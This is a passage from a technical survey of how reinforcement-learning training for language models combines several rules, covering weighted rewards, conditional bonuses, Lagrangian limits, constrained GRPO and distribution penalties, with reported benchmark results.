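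In this example the policy is maximising the reward as written, so the fault lies in the sum. A smaller weight on brevity would help, but the right weight depends on the problem. If η is the chance that a brief answer is correct, and a careful answer is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, the careful strategy earns more by

(1 − η) · (ρ − w)

where w is the brevity weight and correctness has a weight of 1. The weight must therefore be below ρ, which is 0.9 in the example but close to zero for a problem that the model can hardly ever solve. GRPO makes this worse, because in a group with no correct answers the brevity reward has its full effect at any weight. The analysis leaves out one hopeful possibility, that the policy learns to be correct and brief together.

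The experiments by Li and colleagues support the prediction about weights. In one, the model received a second reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. When correctness had nine times as much weight, the second reward had little effect on Qwen3-4B, which solved 61.6% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. With the same weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4.0% of problems, so a weight that is safe for one model can make another fail at the task.

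Adding a rule does less harm if the main task already requires it. For example, a program has to run before it can pass its tests. Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors to rewards for passing tests and for brevity. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors on one benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the share of tests passed barely changed. Li and colleagues rewarded programs for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. With equal weights, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write programs that exit at once and solved none of the test problems.

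### Paying a bonus only for correct answers

A conditional reward keeps an easy rule from competing with a hard one by rewarding the easy rule only when the output also meets the hard one. If the hard rule is correctness and the easy one is brevity, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 1, and a correct short answer 2. Liu and colleagues compared this with reducing the weight on the length reward, using DeepSeek-R1-7B and GDPO throughout. The averages cover AIME 2024 and four other mathematics benchmarks.

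| Length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy | Average over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Weight 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Weight 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| Weight 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Weight 1, correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Weight 0.25, correct answers only | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

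Halving the length weight barely changed either result. Giving the bonus only for correct answers raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A hospital with a strict limit on note length might reject that trade-off. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain in accuracy is between one and two problems. Across all five benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points. Without a model trained on correctness alone, the experiment can't show how much the length rule still lowers accuracy.

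Li and colleagues include that comparison. They added a bonus to the reward for answers under 200 tokens and measured how often Qwen3-4B solved a problem within four attempts.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness and brevity, weighted nine to one | 21.3% | 9 |
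| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| Reward only for answers both correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Correctness, with a bonus for brevity if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Four of the methods taught the model to guess an answer without working it out. The conditional bonus avoided this and shortened the answers by 44% compared with rewarding correctness alone, but scored 5.3 points lower. Different length limits probably explain much of why MO-GRPO collapsed and GDPO succeeded, even though both normalise each rule in the same way, since 4,000 tokens leave room for a solution and 200 often do not.

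The reward that required answers to be both correct and brief also failed, even though it gave nothing for wrong answers. It also gave nothing for correct but long solutions, while a bare guess was always short and so was rewarded whenever it was right. The first checker for the medication orders has the same form, since it returns 0 for a safe order with a 61-word note. A conditional bonus would still reward the safe dose. All-or-nothing rewards can work when the easy rule doesn't compete with the hard one. The chemistry model ether0 got no reward for a correct answer in the wrong format, but the format allowed it to reason at length, and SFT had already taught it the format.

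A designer using a conditional reward must decide which rule comes first. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training briefly on each reward alone and prioritizing the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. Correctness came first in every experiment, but the rule that changes the policy least is not necessarily the most important. The hospital can simply put the dose first, although a bonus for brevity would still discourage necessary warnings.

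### A study of 48 configurations

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested how to combine scores on a task with many rules. The policy reads a description of a business process, such as handling an insurance claim, and writes a diagram of it as structured text. A program converts the text into BPMN, a standard notation for such diagrams, and rejects output that it can't convert. Valid diagrams receive scores on 38 metrics in three groups:

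- Syntax: 16 rules of the notation, such as a matching join for every split in the flow.
- Readability: 15 measures of complexity, which mostly favour small and simple diagrams.
- Fidelity: seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

Each group's score is the average of its metrics, from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the three group scores, and an invalid output gets −1 in most versions.

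The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with GSPO, which normalises rewards within each group as GRPO does but works with the probabilities of whole outputs. They sampled four outputs per description. The 48 configurations combine two models, two starting points (with or without SFT on 1,552 examples), six rewards, and output with or without a grammar that blocks malformed text. The grammar applies only after training, so there are 24 trained models.

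The table shows results on 105 new descriptions for models that started from SFT and used no grammar. The scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Training | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, equal weights, no penalty | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
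| Qwen, SFT only | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, equal weights, no penalty | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

Reinforcement learning made far more outputs valid and substantially improved readability for both models. Fidelity rose slightly for Llama and did not change significantly for Qwen. This fits the pattern of models improving most on the rules that are easiest to satisfy, since a model can always draw a simpler diagram but must understand the description to draw a faithful one. Readability also became much more consistent, with Llama's standard deviation falling from 0.085 to 0.013. Consistency alone is a poor sign of quality, because a model that draws the same simple diagram every time is also consistent.

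Rombach and colleagues drew four further conclusions:

- Equal weights work best. Weighting one group 3:1:1 over the others failed to improve it and could make training collapse. Llama's syntax score was only 0.662 when syntax had the largest weight.
- Llama needs SFT before reinforcement learning, while Qwen does not and loses some fidelity from it.
- The grammar made no clear difference to well-trained models. It modestly increased the number of valid outputs from weaker ones, without correcting their other faults.
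- The penalty for invalid outputs kept Qwen from using one template. Without it, Qwen drew nearly the same small diagram for every description, meeting about 12 of the 16 syntax rules. Its syntax scores had a standard deviation of 0.002.

### Two identical rewards

Two of the study's six rewards are mathematically the same equal-weight sum, computed by separate programs, so they provide an unintended test of these conclusions. Llama with SFT scored 0.869 on syntax with one and 0.926 with the other. Without SFT, the scores were 0.839 with 39 valid outputs and 0.664 with 88. Because the weights are the same, the gaps must come from chance or some difference between the programs.

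Rombach and colleagues trained each setting once. Their significance tests compare the outputs of two trained models across many descriptions, so they can show that the models differ, but not that a second training run with the same reward would give the same result. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a study of video reasoning, ran its main comparison three times. It found that fixed weights favouring accuracy gave a gain of 2.3 points, with a spread of only 0.3 points between runs.

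Treating the two identical rewards as repeated runs gives a rough measure of variation for every comparison of weights.

| Model and starting point | Favoured group | Its score with equal weights, two runs | Its score when favoured 3:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | Syntax | 0.869, 0.926 | 0.662 |
| Llama, SFT | Readability | 0.923, 0.934 | 0.813 |
| Llama, SFT | Fidelity | 0.592, 0.594 | 0.564 |
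| Llama, no SFT | Syntax | 0.839, 0.664 | 0.769 |
| Llama, no SFT | Readability | 0.937, 0.885 | 0.929 |
| Llama, no SFT | Fidelity | 0.577, 0.546 | 0.588 |
| Qwen, SFT | Syntax | 0.876, 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Qwen, SFT | Readability | 0.922, 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Qwen, SFT | Fidelity | 0.584, 0.567 | 0.548 |
| Qwen, no SFT | Syntax | 0.895, 0.875 | 0.898 |
| Qwen, no SFT | Readability | 0.904, 0.920 | 0.938 |
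| Qwen, no SFT | Fidelity | 0.609, 0.601 | 0.594 |

The favoured group scored below both equal-weight runs in five cases, between them in three and above both in four. The failures are most consistent for Llama with SFT. Results elsewhere are mixed, so the evidence only weakly supports equal weights as a general rule.

Llama's collapse on syntax also seems less due to the weights than it first appears. The syntax-weighted run scored 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551 on the three groups. One of the equal-weight runs without SFT scored 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546, so the two probably ended up drawing similar diagrams. The syntax-weighted run got stuck at a policy that was poor even by its own reward. Under the 3:1:1 formula, its valid diagrams average 0.68, while those of the better equal-weight model average 0.86.

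The claim that Llama needs SFT is also doubtful. Without SFT, the run that favoured fidelity scored 0.867 on syntax and 0.935 on readability, with 93 valid outputs, close to the results with SFT. Qwen's loss of fidelity after SFT is better supported because it appears with both of the identical rewards, as do the gains in readability and valid outputs from reinforcement learning after SFT.

The invalidity penalty had no significant effect on Llama's scores. A likely reason is that a score of 0 was already a severe penalty when valid diagrams scored about 0.8. For example, in a group with one invalid output and three valid diagrams scoring 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, the invalid output is already 0.76 below the lowest valid one. Rombach and colleagues instead say that SFT had already solved the problem of validity, but only 36 of Llama's 105 outputs were valid after SFT.

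| Score for the invalid output | Advantages of the valid diagrams | Advantage of the invalid output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.64, +0.58, +0.52 | −1.73 |
| −1 | +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 | −1.73 |

The larger penalty shrinks the differences between valid diagrams by more than half without increasing the pressure against invalid output, so it could have slowed Qwen's drift towards simple diagrams. When training started without SFT, Qwen's syntax score was also lower without the penalty (0.784) than with it (0.875), which suggests that the effect is more than chance.

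The researchers think a penalty for invalid output preserves variety because different descriptions need different structures to be valid. But Qwen's single template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, more than the model trained with the penalty managed with its varied diagrams. The template also earned less under the equal-weight formula, averaging 0.75 for valid diagrams compared with 0.79. Repeating the training several times with and without the penalty would show whether removing it reliably produces a template or only did so in this run.

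## Rules as limits with a threshold

A suitable weight for a rule is hard to find because its effect depends on the model, the task and the other rules. A hospital can more easily say how often it will tolerate violations. For example, it might allow up to 5% of draft orders to exceed the maximum dose if a pharmacist checks every draft. A rule in this form is a constraint, and training can adjust the weight until the model satisfies the constraint.

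### The constrained problem

Give each output a cost cₖ for rule k, equal to 1 if the output breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The expected cost is then the violation rate. If dₖ is the highest rate the designer will accept, the problem is

maximise J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
subject to E[cₖ(x, y)] ≤ dₖ for every rule k

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives this form for a single cost. Reinforcement-learning researchers describe an ordinary task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and rewards. Adding limits on expected costs makes it a constrained Markov decision process.

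The usual solution gives each rule a Lagrange multiplier λₖ, a penalty weight that cannot be negative, and combines everything in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σₖ λₖ · (E[cₖ] − dₖ)

Training seeks the policy with the largest L when the multipliers are chosen to make L as small as possible for each policy. If a policy exceeds a limit, the bracket for that rule is positive, so a large enough multiplier can make L arbitrarily low. If a policy meets every limit, no multiplier can make L lower than J. The best policy by this measure is therefore the one with the highest J among those that meet every limit.

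In practice, training alternates between two updates:

1. Policy update: keep the multipliers fixed and train on the reward r − Σₖ λₖcₖ. The thresholds are constants, so they don't affect this step.
2. Multiplier update: measure each violation rate vₖ in the latest batch and set λₖ to max(0, λₖ + η · (vₖ − dₖ)), where η is a step size.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose the reference model exceeds the maximum dose in 20% of orders and the limit is 5%. For simplicity, assume that the rest of the reward does not depend on the dose and that the policy reaches its optimum after every multiplier update, although real training usually takes only a small step. A multiplier of λ then multiplies the odds of an overdose by exp(−λ/β), according to the exponential formula. The table uses β = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting multiplier of zero.

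| Update | Violation rate before | Change in multiplier | New multiplier | Violation rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = +0.300 | 0.300 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2 × (0.0123 − 0.05) = −0.075 | 0.225 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2 × (0.0257 − 0.05) = −0.049 | 0.176 | 4.1% |

The first update raises the multiplier too far, making the policy stricter than it needs to be, so the next two updates lower the multiplier. It eventually settles at about 0.156, where the violation rate is exactly 5%.

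With a step size of 5, the multiplier ends up alternating between about 0.10 and 0.27, and the violation rate between 8.3% and 1.7%. The violation rate averages 5%, but training might stop on the policy that breaks the rule 8.3% of the time. The usual convergence guarantee covers only averages over the course of training, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to obtain a guarantee for the final policy.

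### What a limit adds to a fixed weight

In this example, training with a fixed penalty of 0.156 from the start would lead to the same policy. This is true more generally. As a function of the output probabilities, J is strictly concave because of the KL penalty, and each violation rate is linear. If at least one policy meets all the limits with room to spare, a standard theorem of convex optimisation guarantees that there are multipliers λ* for which the constrained optimum is

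π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − Σₖ λₖ* · cₖ(x, y)) / β)

A weighted sum with fixed weights λ* would give this same policy. Learning the multipliers therefore finds the right weights, but a weighted sum could reach every policy it reaches.

With a limit, the designer doesn't have to search for the weight again when conditions change. Suppose the hospital adds a department where the reference model exceeds the maximum dose in 40% of orders. A fixed penalty of 0.156 would leave 12% of that department's orders over the maximum, while a 5% limit for the department would raise the multiplier to about 0.254.

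The equivalence between a limit and a fixed penalty depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the KL weight β is zero and, before any penalty for breaking the dose rule, an overdose earns a reward of 1 and a permitted dose earns 0.8. Under a 5% limit, the best policy writes overdoses exactly 5% of the time. With a fixed penalty below 0.2 per overdose, the best policy always writes overdoses, and with one above 0.2 it always writes permitted doses. At exactly 0.2 all policies score the same, so no fixed penalty makes the 5% policy the only best one.

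The theorem also assumes that training can set every output's probability freely. A neural network's parameters don't allow this, so a penalty that changes during training may lead to a different policy from a constant penalty, even if both end at the same value.

### Three early versions

Language-model researchers first used such limits in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a learned model of people's preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and to label each answer as safe or harmful. They used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model meant to give harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. They then trained the policy to maximise the reward, using a multiplier to control the average cost.

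After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The constraint was only one cause, because each round also used new annotations, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too little emphasis on safety, and weights of 5 or more put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the learned multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, a suitable fixed weight should do equally well, so a finer search might have closed the gap.

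Their limit on the average of graded costs is weaker than a limit on the share of harmful answers. For example, one answer with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 average to zero. Costs of 0 or 1 avoid this problem.

Several later methods are meant to simplify or strengthen Safe RLHF. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than standard RLHF, and proposes aligning the model in separate steps. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the learned multiplier. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

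Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to prevent over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one score for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. In preliminary runs, they found the value of each score beyond which other measures of text quality began to fall. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while holding both scores at these values. The multipliers on the scores can become negative, which pushes down a score that has risen too far.

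Across five runs, this method gave better text quality than a fixed weighted sum tuned with the same number of preliminary runs, and it remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the method needs some way to measure real quality before training. Quality was measured automatically, so it is unclear whether people would have preferred the replies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method, found that the function used to bound the multipliers kept them high for too long after the policy had met a limit, and replaced that function with simple clipping.

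*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a method that enforces constraints without multipliers, so there are no multiplier updates to tune. Its "mixture of judges" consists of programs and language models that check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or a refusal is unnecessary. An output that fails any check counts as a violation. Training makes compliant outputs with high reward more likely and, in some versions, makes violations with low reward less likely.

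Xu and colleagues compared the method with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their method beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, and by 5% on HumanEval, a programming test. PPO's programming scores fell sharply late in training, while the new method's scores kept improving. The new method also used a separate reward model and separate training settings for each type of task, so the constraints may account for only part of the gain.

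### Why GRPO distorts the multipliers

A multiplier works only if raising it makes training enforce the rule more strongly. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that ordinary GRPO breaks this link. Suppose the training program first combines the reward R and the costs Cₖ into one score:

S = λ_R · R − Σₖ λₖ · Cₖ

GRPO then normalises S, dividing by its standard deviation σ_S. Write Zₖ for cost k after subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation σₖ, and define Z_R and σ_R in the same way for the reward. Each cost's distance from its mean is σₖZₖ, so the advantage is

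A = (λ_R · σ_R / σ_S) · Z_R − Σₖ (λₖ · σₖ / σ_S) · Zₖ

The effective multiplier is therefore λₖσₖ/σ_S, so it depends on the rule's spread, as it does with a fixed weight. For a pass-or-fail rule, σₖ is √(v(1 − v)), where v is the violation rate in the group. σₖ is 0.40 when 20% of the outputs break the rule and 0.22 when 5% do. As violations become rarer, the rule loses influence relative to the reward even if λₖ stays the same.

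The distortion can also go the other way, because the multiplier λ cancels out when only one score varies within a group. If 16 orders earn the same reward and one is an overdose, the overdose's advantage is −3.9 whether λ is 0.9 or 0.001. Yet a multiplier close to zero should let training concentrate on the reward.

Constrained GRPO uses the same remedy as GDPO, normalising the reward and each cost separately, but with learned multipliers in place of fixed weights:

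A = λ_R · Z_R − Σₖ λₖ · Zₖ

The same overdose now gets about −3.5 when λ is 0.9 and −0.004 when λ is 0.001. Girgis and colleagues scale the multipliers so that they and the reward's weight add up to 1. A badly broken rule can then dominate the update without making it much larger. With this scaling, training no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, so the match between limits and fixed weights is only approximate.

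They first tested the method in a small simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery. The limit for each violation rate was 1%. When the program combined the scores before normalising, both rates quickly fell almost to zero and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. Normalising the scores separately let the rates rise towards 1%, which gave the agent more freedom to reach the goal. The results also varied less across five runs.

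### Driving within limits

The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to plan four seconds of driving in NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. The benchmark's score is an average, from 0 to 1, of measures such as progress and comfort, but the score is 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light.

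Girgis and colleagues set limits of 1% on violations of the first three of these rules. They set no limit for traffic lights because the model almost always obeyed them. They compared the learned limits with fixed weights and with using the benchmark score itself as the reward. The "tuned" weights put 80% of the weight on staying in the drivable area, where the model was weakest after SFT. The last three columns refer to the real scenes.

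| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | In drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 |
| Benchmark score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| Equal weights, combined first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 |
| Equal weights, normalised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 |
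| Tuned weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 |
| Learned limits, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 |
| Learned limits, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 |
| PPO with learned limits | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 |

Only the methods with learned limits improved on SFT in the real scenes. With equal weights, the model learned to make fast progress and leave the road more often. Using the benchmark score as the reward failed too, probably because a plan that breaks any rule scores zero, however close it comes to complying.

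Most of the improvement came from learning the multipliers. When the scores were combined before normalising, replacing equal weights with learned limits raised the result from 0.445 to 0.743. Normalising the scores separately added another 0.031 in the real scenes and 0.080 in the synthetic ones, which start the car in a bad position to test whether it can recover. PPO with learned limits did slightly better in the synthetic scenes, but it requires training a second network. Girgis and colleagues report one result per method for driving, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

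The best model in the real scenes still missed its targets. It stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of scenes against a target of 99%, and progress fell from 0.836 to 0.796. It had met the drivable-area limit during training, but the test scenes were harder. Training enforces a limit only in the situations it covers, so the violation rate can rise when the situations change.

### Accuracy as a limit on brevity

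Girgis and colleagues also applied the method to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They made brevity the reward and limited how often answers could be incorrect, break the required format or fail to be whole numbers. This prevents the easy rule from displacing the hard one, because shorter answers bring a net gain only while accuracy stays high enough. They required 99% compliance for format and whole numbers, and set the accuracy target according to model size.

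| Model size | Accuracy target | GDPO | Limits, combined first | Limits, normalised separately | PPO with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% (297 tokens) | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% (330) | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% (127) | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) | 89.1% (328) |

Constrained GRPO was more accurate than GDPO at every model size. With the largest model, PPO was slightly more accurate than constrained GRPO, but its answers were 28% longer. The accuracy gap between constrained GRPO and GDPO partly reflects different trade-offs between accuracy and length. GDPO's answers were only half as long as constrained GRPO's with the largest model, and different weights could have favoured accuracy.

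All the methods with limits met the accuracy targets on the training problems but missed them on the test problems. Constrained GRPO fell short on the test by 3.8 points with the smallest model, 9.8 with the middle one and 6.3 with the largest. The team had set lower targets for the smaller models because a limit that a model cannot meet can stall training. The multiplier on that limit keeps rising until the reward and the other rules have almost no influence.

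Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, do the reverse, with correctness as the reward and a limit on average length. If B is the budget in tokens and L the length of an answer, the obvious cost is (L − B)/B. In their experiments this cost made answers collapse to a few tokens early in training, because it rewards shortening even an answer that is already within the budget. They replaced it with

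c = max(0, (L − B)/B)

Answers within the budget now incur no penalty. The multiplier still rises when the average length exceeds B and falls when it is below B. Capping the multiplier at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer allowed, stops a correct long answer from scoring below a wrong short one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens then scores at least 0.5, and a wrong answer scores at most 0.

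LACONIC combines the reward and the cost before normalising, so even a small multiplier can have a large effect when all the answers in a group are correct. Clipping the cost limits this effect because the clipped cost is the same for all answers within the budget.

| Model and training | Average accuracy, four mathematics benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, before training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
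| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, before training | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

LACONIC shortened answers by 52% and 71% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 2.1 points. GRPO without a length budget also shortened them, by 33% and 51%, perhaps because training capped answer length. LACONIC's answers were 29% and 40% shorter than GRPO's and no less accurate.

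The budget applies to the average over all problems, so the model can use more tokens on hard ones. With a budget of 2,000, it used 1,556 tokens on MATH problems and 3,976 on AIME problems. The test averages also exceeded the budget, by 23% for the first model and 94% for the second. A developer who needs a particular average in use would have to set a lower budget and measure the result.

### What a rate limit cannot promise

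A model that meets a 5% limit can still write an overdose for any patient. Dai and colleagues began with a stricter problem, in which every possible answer had to be safe, and replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the original condition. Xu and colleagues state their constraint as compliance with probability 1, but their training only makes violations less likely. (*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) restates the condition as a probability above 0, which almost any policy satisfies.)

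Very low limits are also hard to enforce. If one order in 10,000 is an overdose, a batch of 1,000 orders contains none about 90% of the time. Those batches give the policy no example to learn from, and the multiplier falls slightly after each one.

An average can also hide a dangerous concentration of errors. Suppose a tenth of patients have kidney disease, and the model exceeds the maximum dose for 41% of them and for 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is 5%, so the multiplier stops rising. The hospital could set a separate limit for patients with kidney disease, but it would have to know about the risk in advance. Even then, it would need a filter that checks every order to stop a particular overdose.

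## Rules as a penalty on the output distribution

A violation rate comes from checking outputs one at a time, so it doesn't work for rules that compare the model's answers to two prompts, such as the rules about rotated images and reordered charts. For these rules, a designer can add a constraint loss to the training loss (the quantity that training reduces). The constraint loss grows as the two answer distributions move apart.

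Suppose a model labels an aerial photograph "harbour" with probability 70% and "beach" with probability 30%. For the same photograph rotated, the probabilities are 40% and 60%. The KL divergence of the rotated distribution from the original one is

0.4 · log(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.19

The training program can calculate how each parameter affects this number and change the parameters to reduce it. This doesn't require the correct label or a successful sample, so a constraint loss can update the model even on images where every sampled answer scores the same and the reward provides no training signal for GRPO.

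### Earlier penalties on distributions

Researchers used penalties of this kind before large language models existed. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) considers a program that learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from mostly unlabelled text. The designer knows that every sentence should contain at least one verb. Posterior regularisation expresses this rule as a set of allowed distributions over labellings, those in which the expected number of verbs is at least one. Training alternates between finding the allowed distribution closest to the model's current one and moving the model towards it. Because the rule applies only to the average, a labelling with no verbs can still have some probability.

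*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the semantic loss for a logical rule as minus the logarithm of the probability that an output drawn at random from the model's distribution satisfies the rule. For example, suppose a classifier gives three labels independent probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rule is that exactly one label applies. The probability of satisfying the rule is 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.014 = 0.572, so the semantic loss is −log 0.572, or about 0.56. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted semantic loss.

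With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the semantic loss raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions raised it to 96.3%, so most of the gain came from pushing the network to give one label a high probability.

Semantic loss is hard to compute for complicated rules. For a language model that writes medication orders, it would require summing the probabilities of every permitted order. A training program could estimate that sum by sampling, but the resulting update would just raise the probability of the sampled orders that comply, much as a pass-or-fail reward does.

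Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, apply the idea to whole texts. A designer can require, for example, that half of all generated biographies be about women. No single biography meets or breaks this rule. Among all the distributions that meet the required averages, the method aims for the one closest to the original model, which is

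p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(Σᵢ λᵢ · φᵢ(x))

Here a(x) is the original model's probability for text x, and φᵢ(x) is a feature, such as one that equals 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a target for each feature's average, and the method finds the λᵢ that meet the targets, as with Lagrange multipliers. The solution in posterior regularisation has the same form, and so does the best policy under a KL penalty, with r/β in place of λφ.

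The method has two stages:

1. Sample many texts from the original model, weight each by exp(λ · φ), and adjust λ until the weighted averages match the targets.
2. Train a policy to imitate p. Each sampled text receives an update in proportion to its weight under the target formula divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it.

The formula gives the right target, but the trained policy may not reach it. The original model wrote about women in 7.4% of biographies. Reaching 50% requires λ = log(92.6/7.4) ≈ 2.53, which multiplies the odds of a biography about a woman by 12.5, but the trained policy reached only about 36%. In another test, Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 40% for biographies about scientists, and the share rose from 1.5% to about 20%.

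The method did preserve variety. When the task was to write very positive text, a policy trained with PPO and a KL penalty wrote one sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another 3,560 times. Each example sentence shown for the distributional method appeared once.

### Comparing an image with its rotated copy

Rotation invariance requires comparing two output distributions, whereas the biography rule fixes an average within one. Cao and colleagues added this comparison to GRPO because stating the rule in the prompt had barely changed accuracy, which went from 8.91% to 8.89% on UCM, a dataset of aerial scenes. Adding a caption the model had written lowered accuracy to 6.42%.

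Their method works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of answers about an image, and the usual rewards for correctness give each answer an advantage Aᵢ.
2. The program transforms the image. It rotates aerial images by a random angle and applies a symmetry transformation to medical ones.
3. The policy receives the transformed image with the same question, which gives a second output distribution, π_T.
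4. The program adds the KL divergence of π_T from the original distribution π to the loss.
5. It also computes the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence Dᵢ between the two distributions. This is the average of their KL divergences from the midpoint between them, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
6. It multiplies each advantage by 1 − Dᵢ.

Training therefore maximises

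average of [(π/π_old) · (1 − Dᵢ) · Aᵢ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π_T ‖ π)

where π_old is the policy that produced the samples and π₀ is the reference model. In the harbour example, the JS divergence is about 0.07, so the advantages shrink by 7%. If the model instead gave "harbour" 90% for the original and 10% for the rotated image, the JS divergence would be 0.53 and the advantages would shrink by more than half.

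The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model and one to eight labelled images per category. The table gives average accuracy on six aerial datasets and five medical ones.

| Training | Aerial, 1 example | Aerial, 8 examples | Medical, 1 example | Medical, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 16.0% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 24.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning | 17.4% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 24.4% |
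| With the rule | 19.7% | 32.3% | 21.5% | 26.8% |

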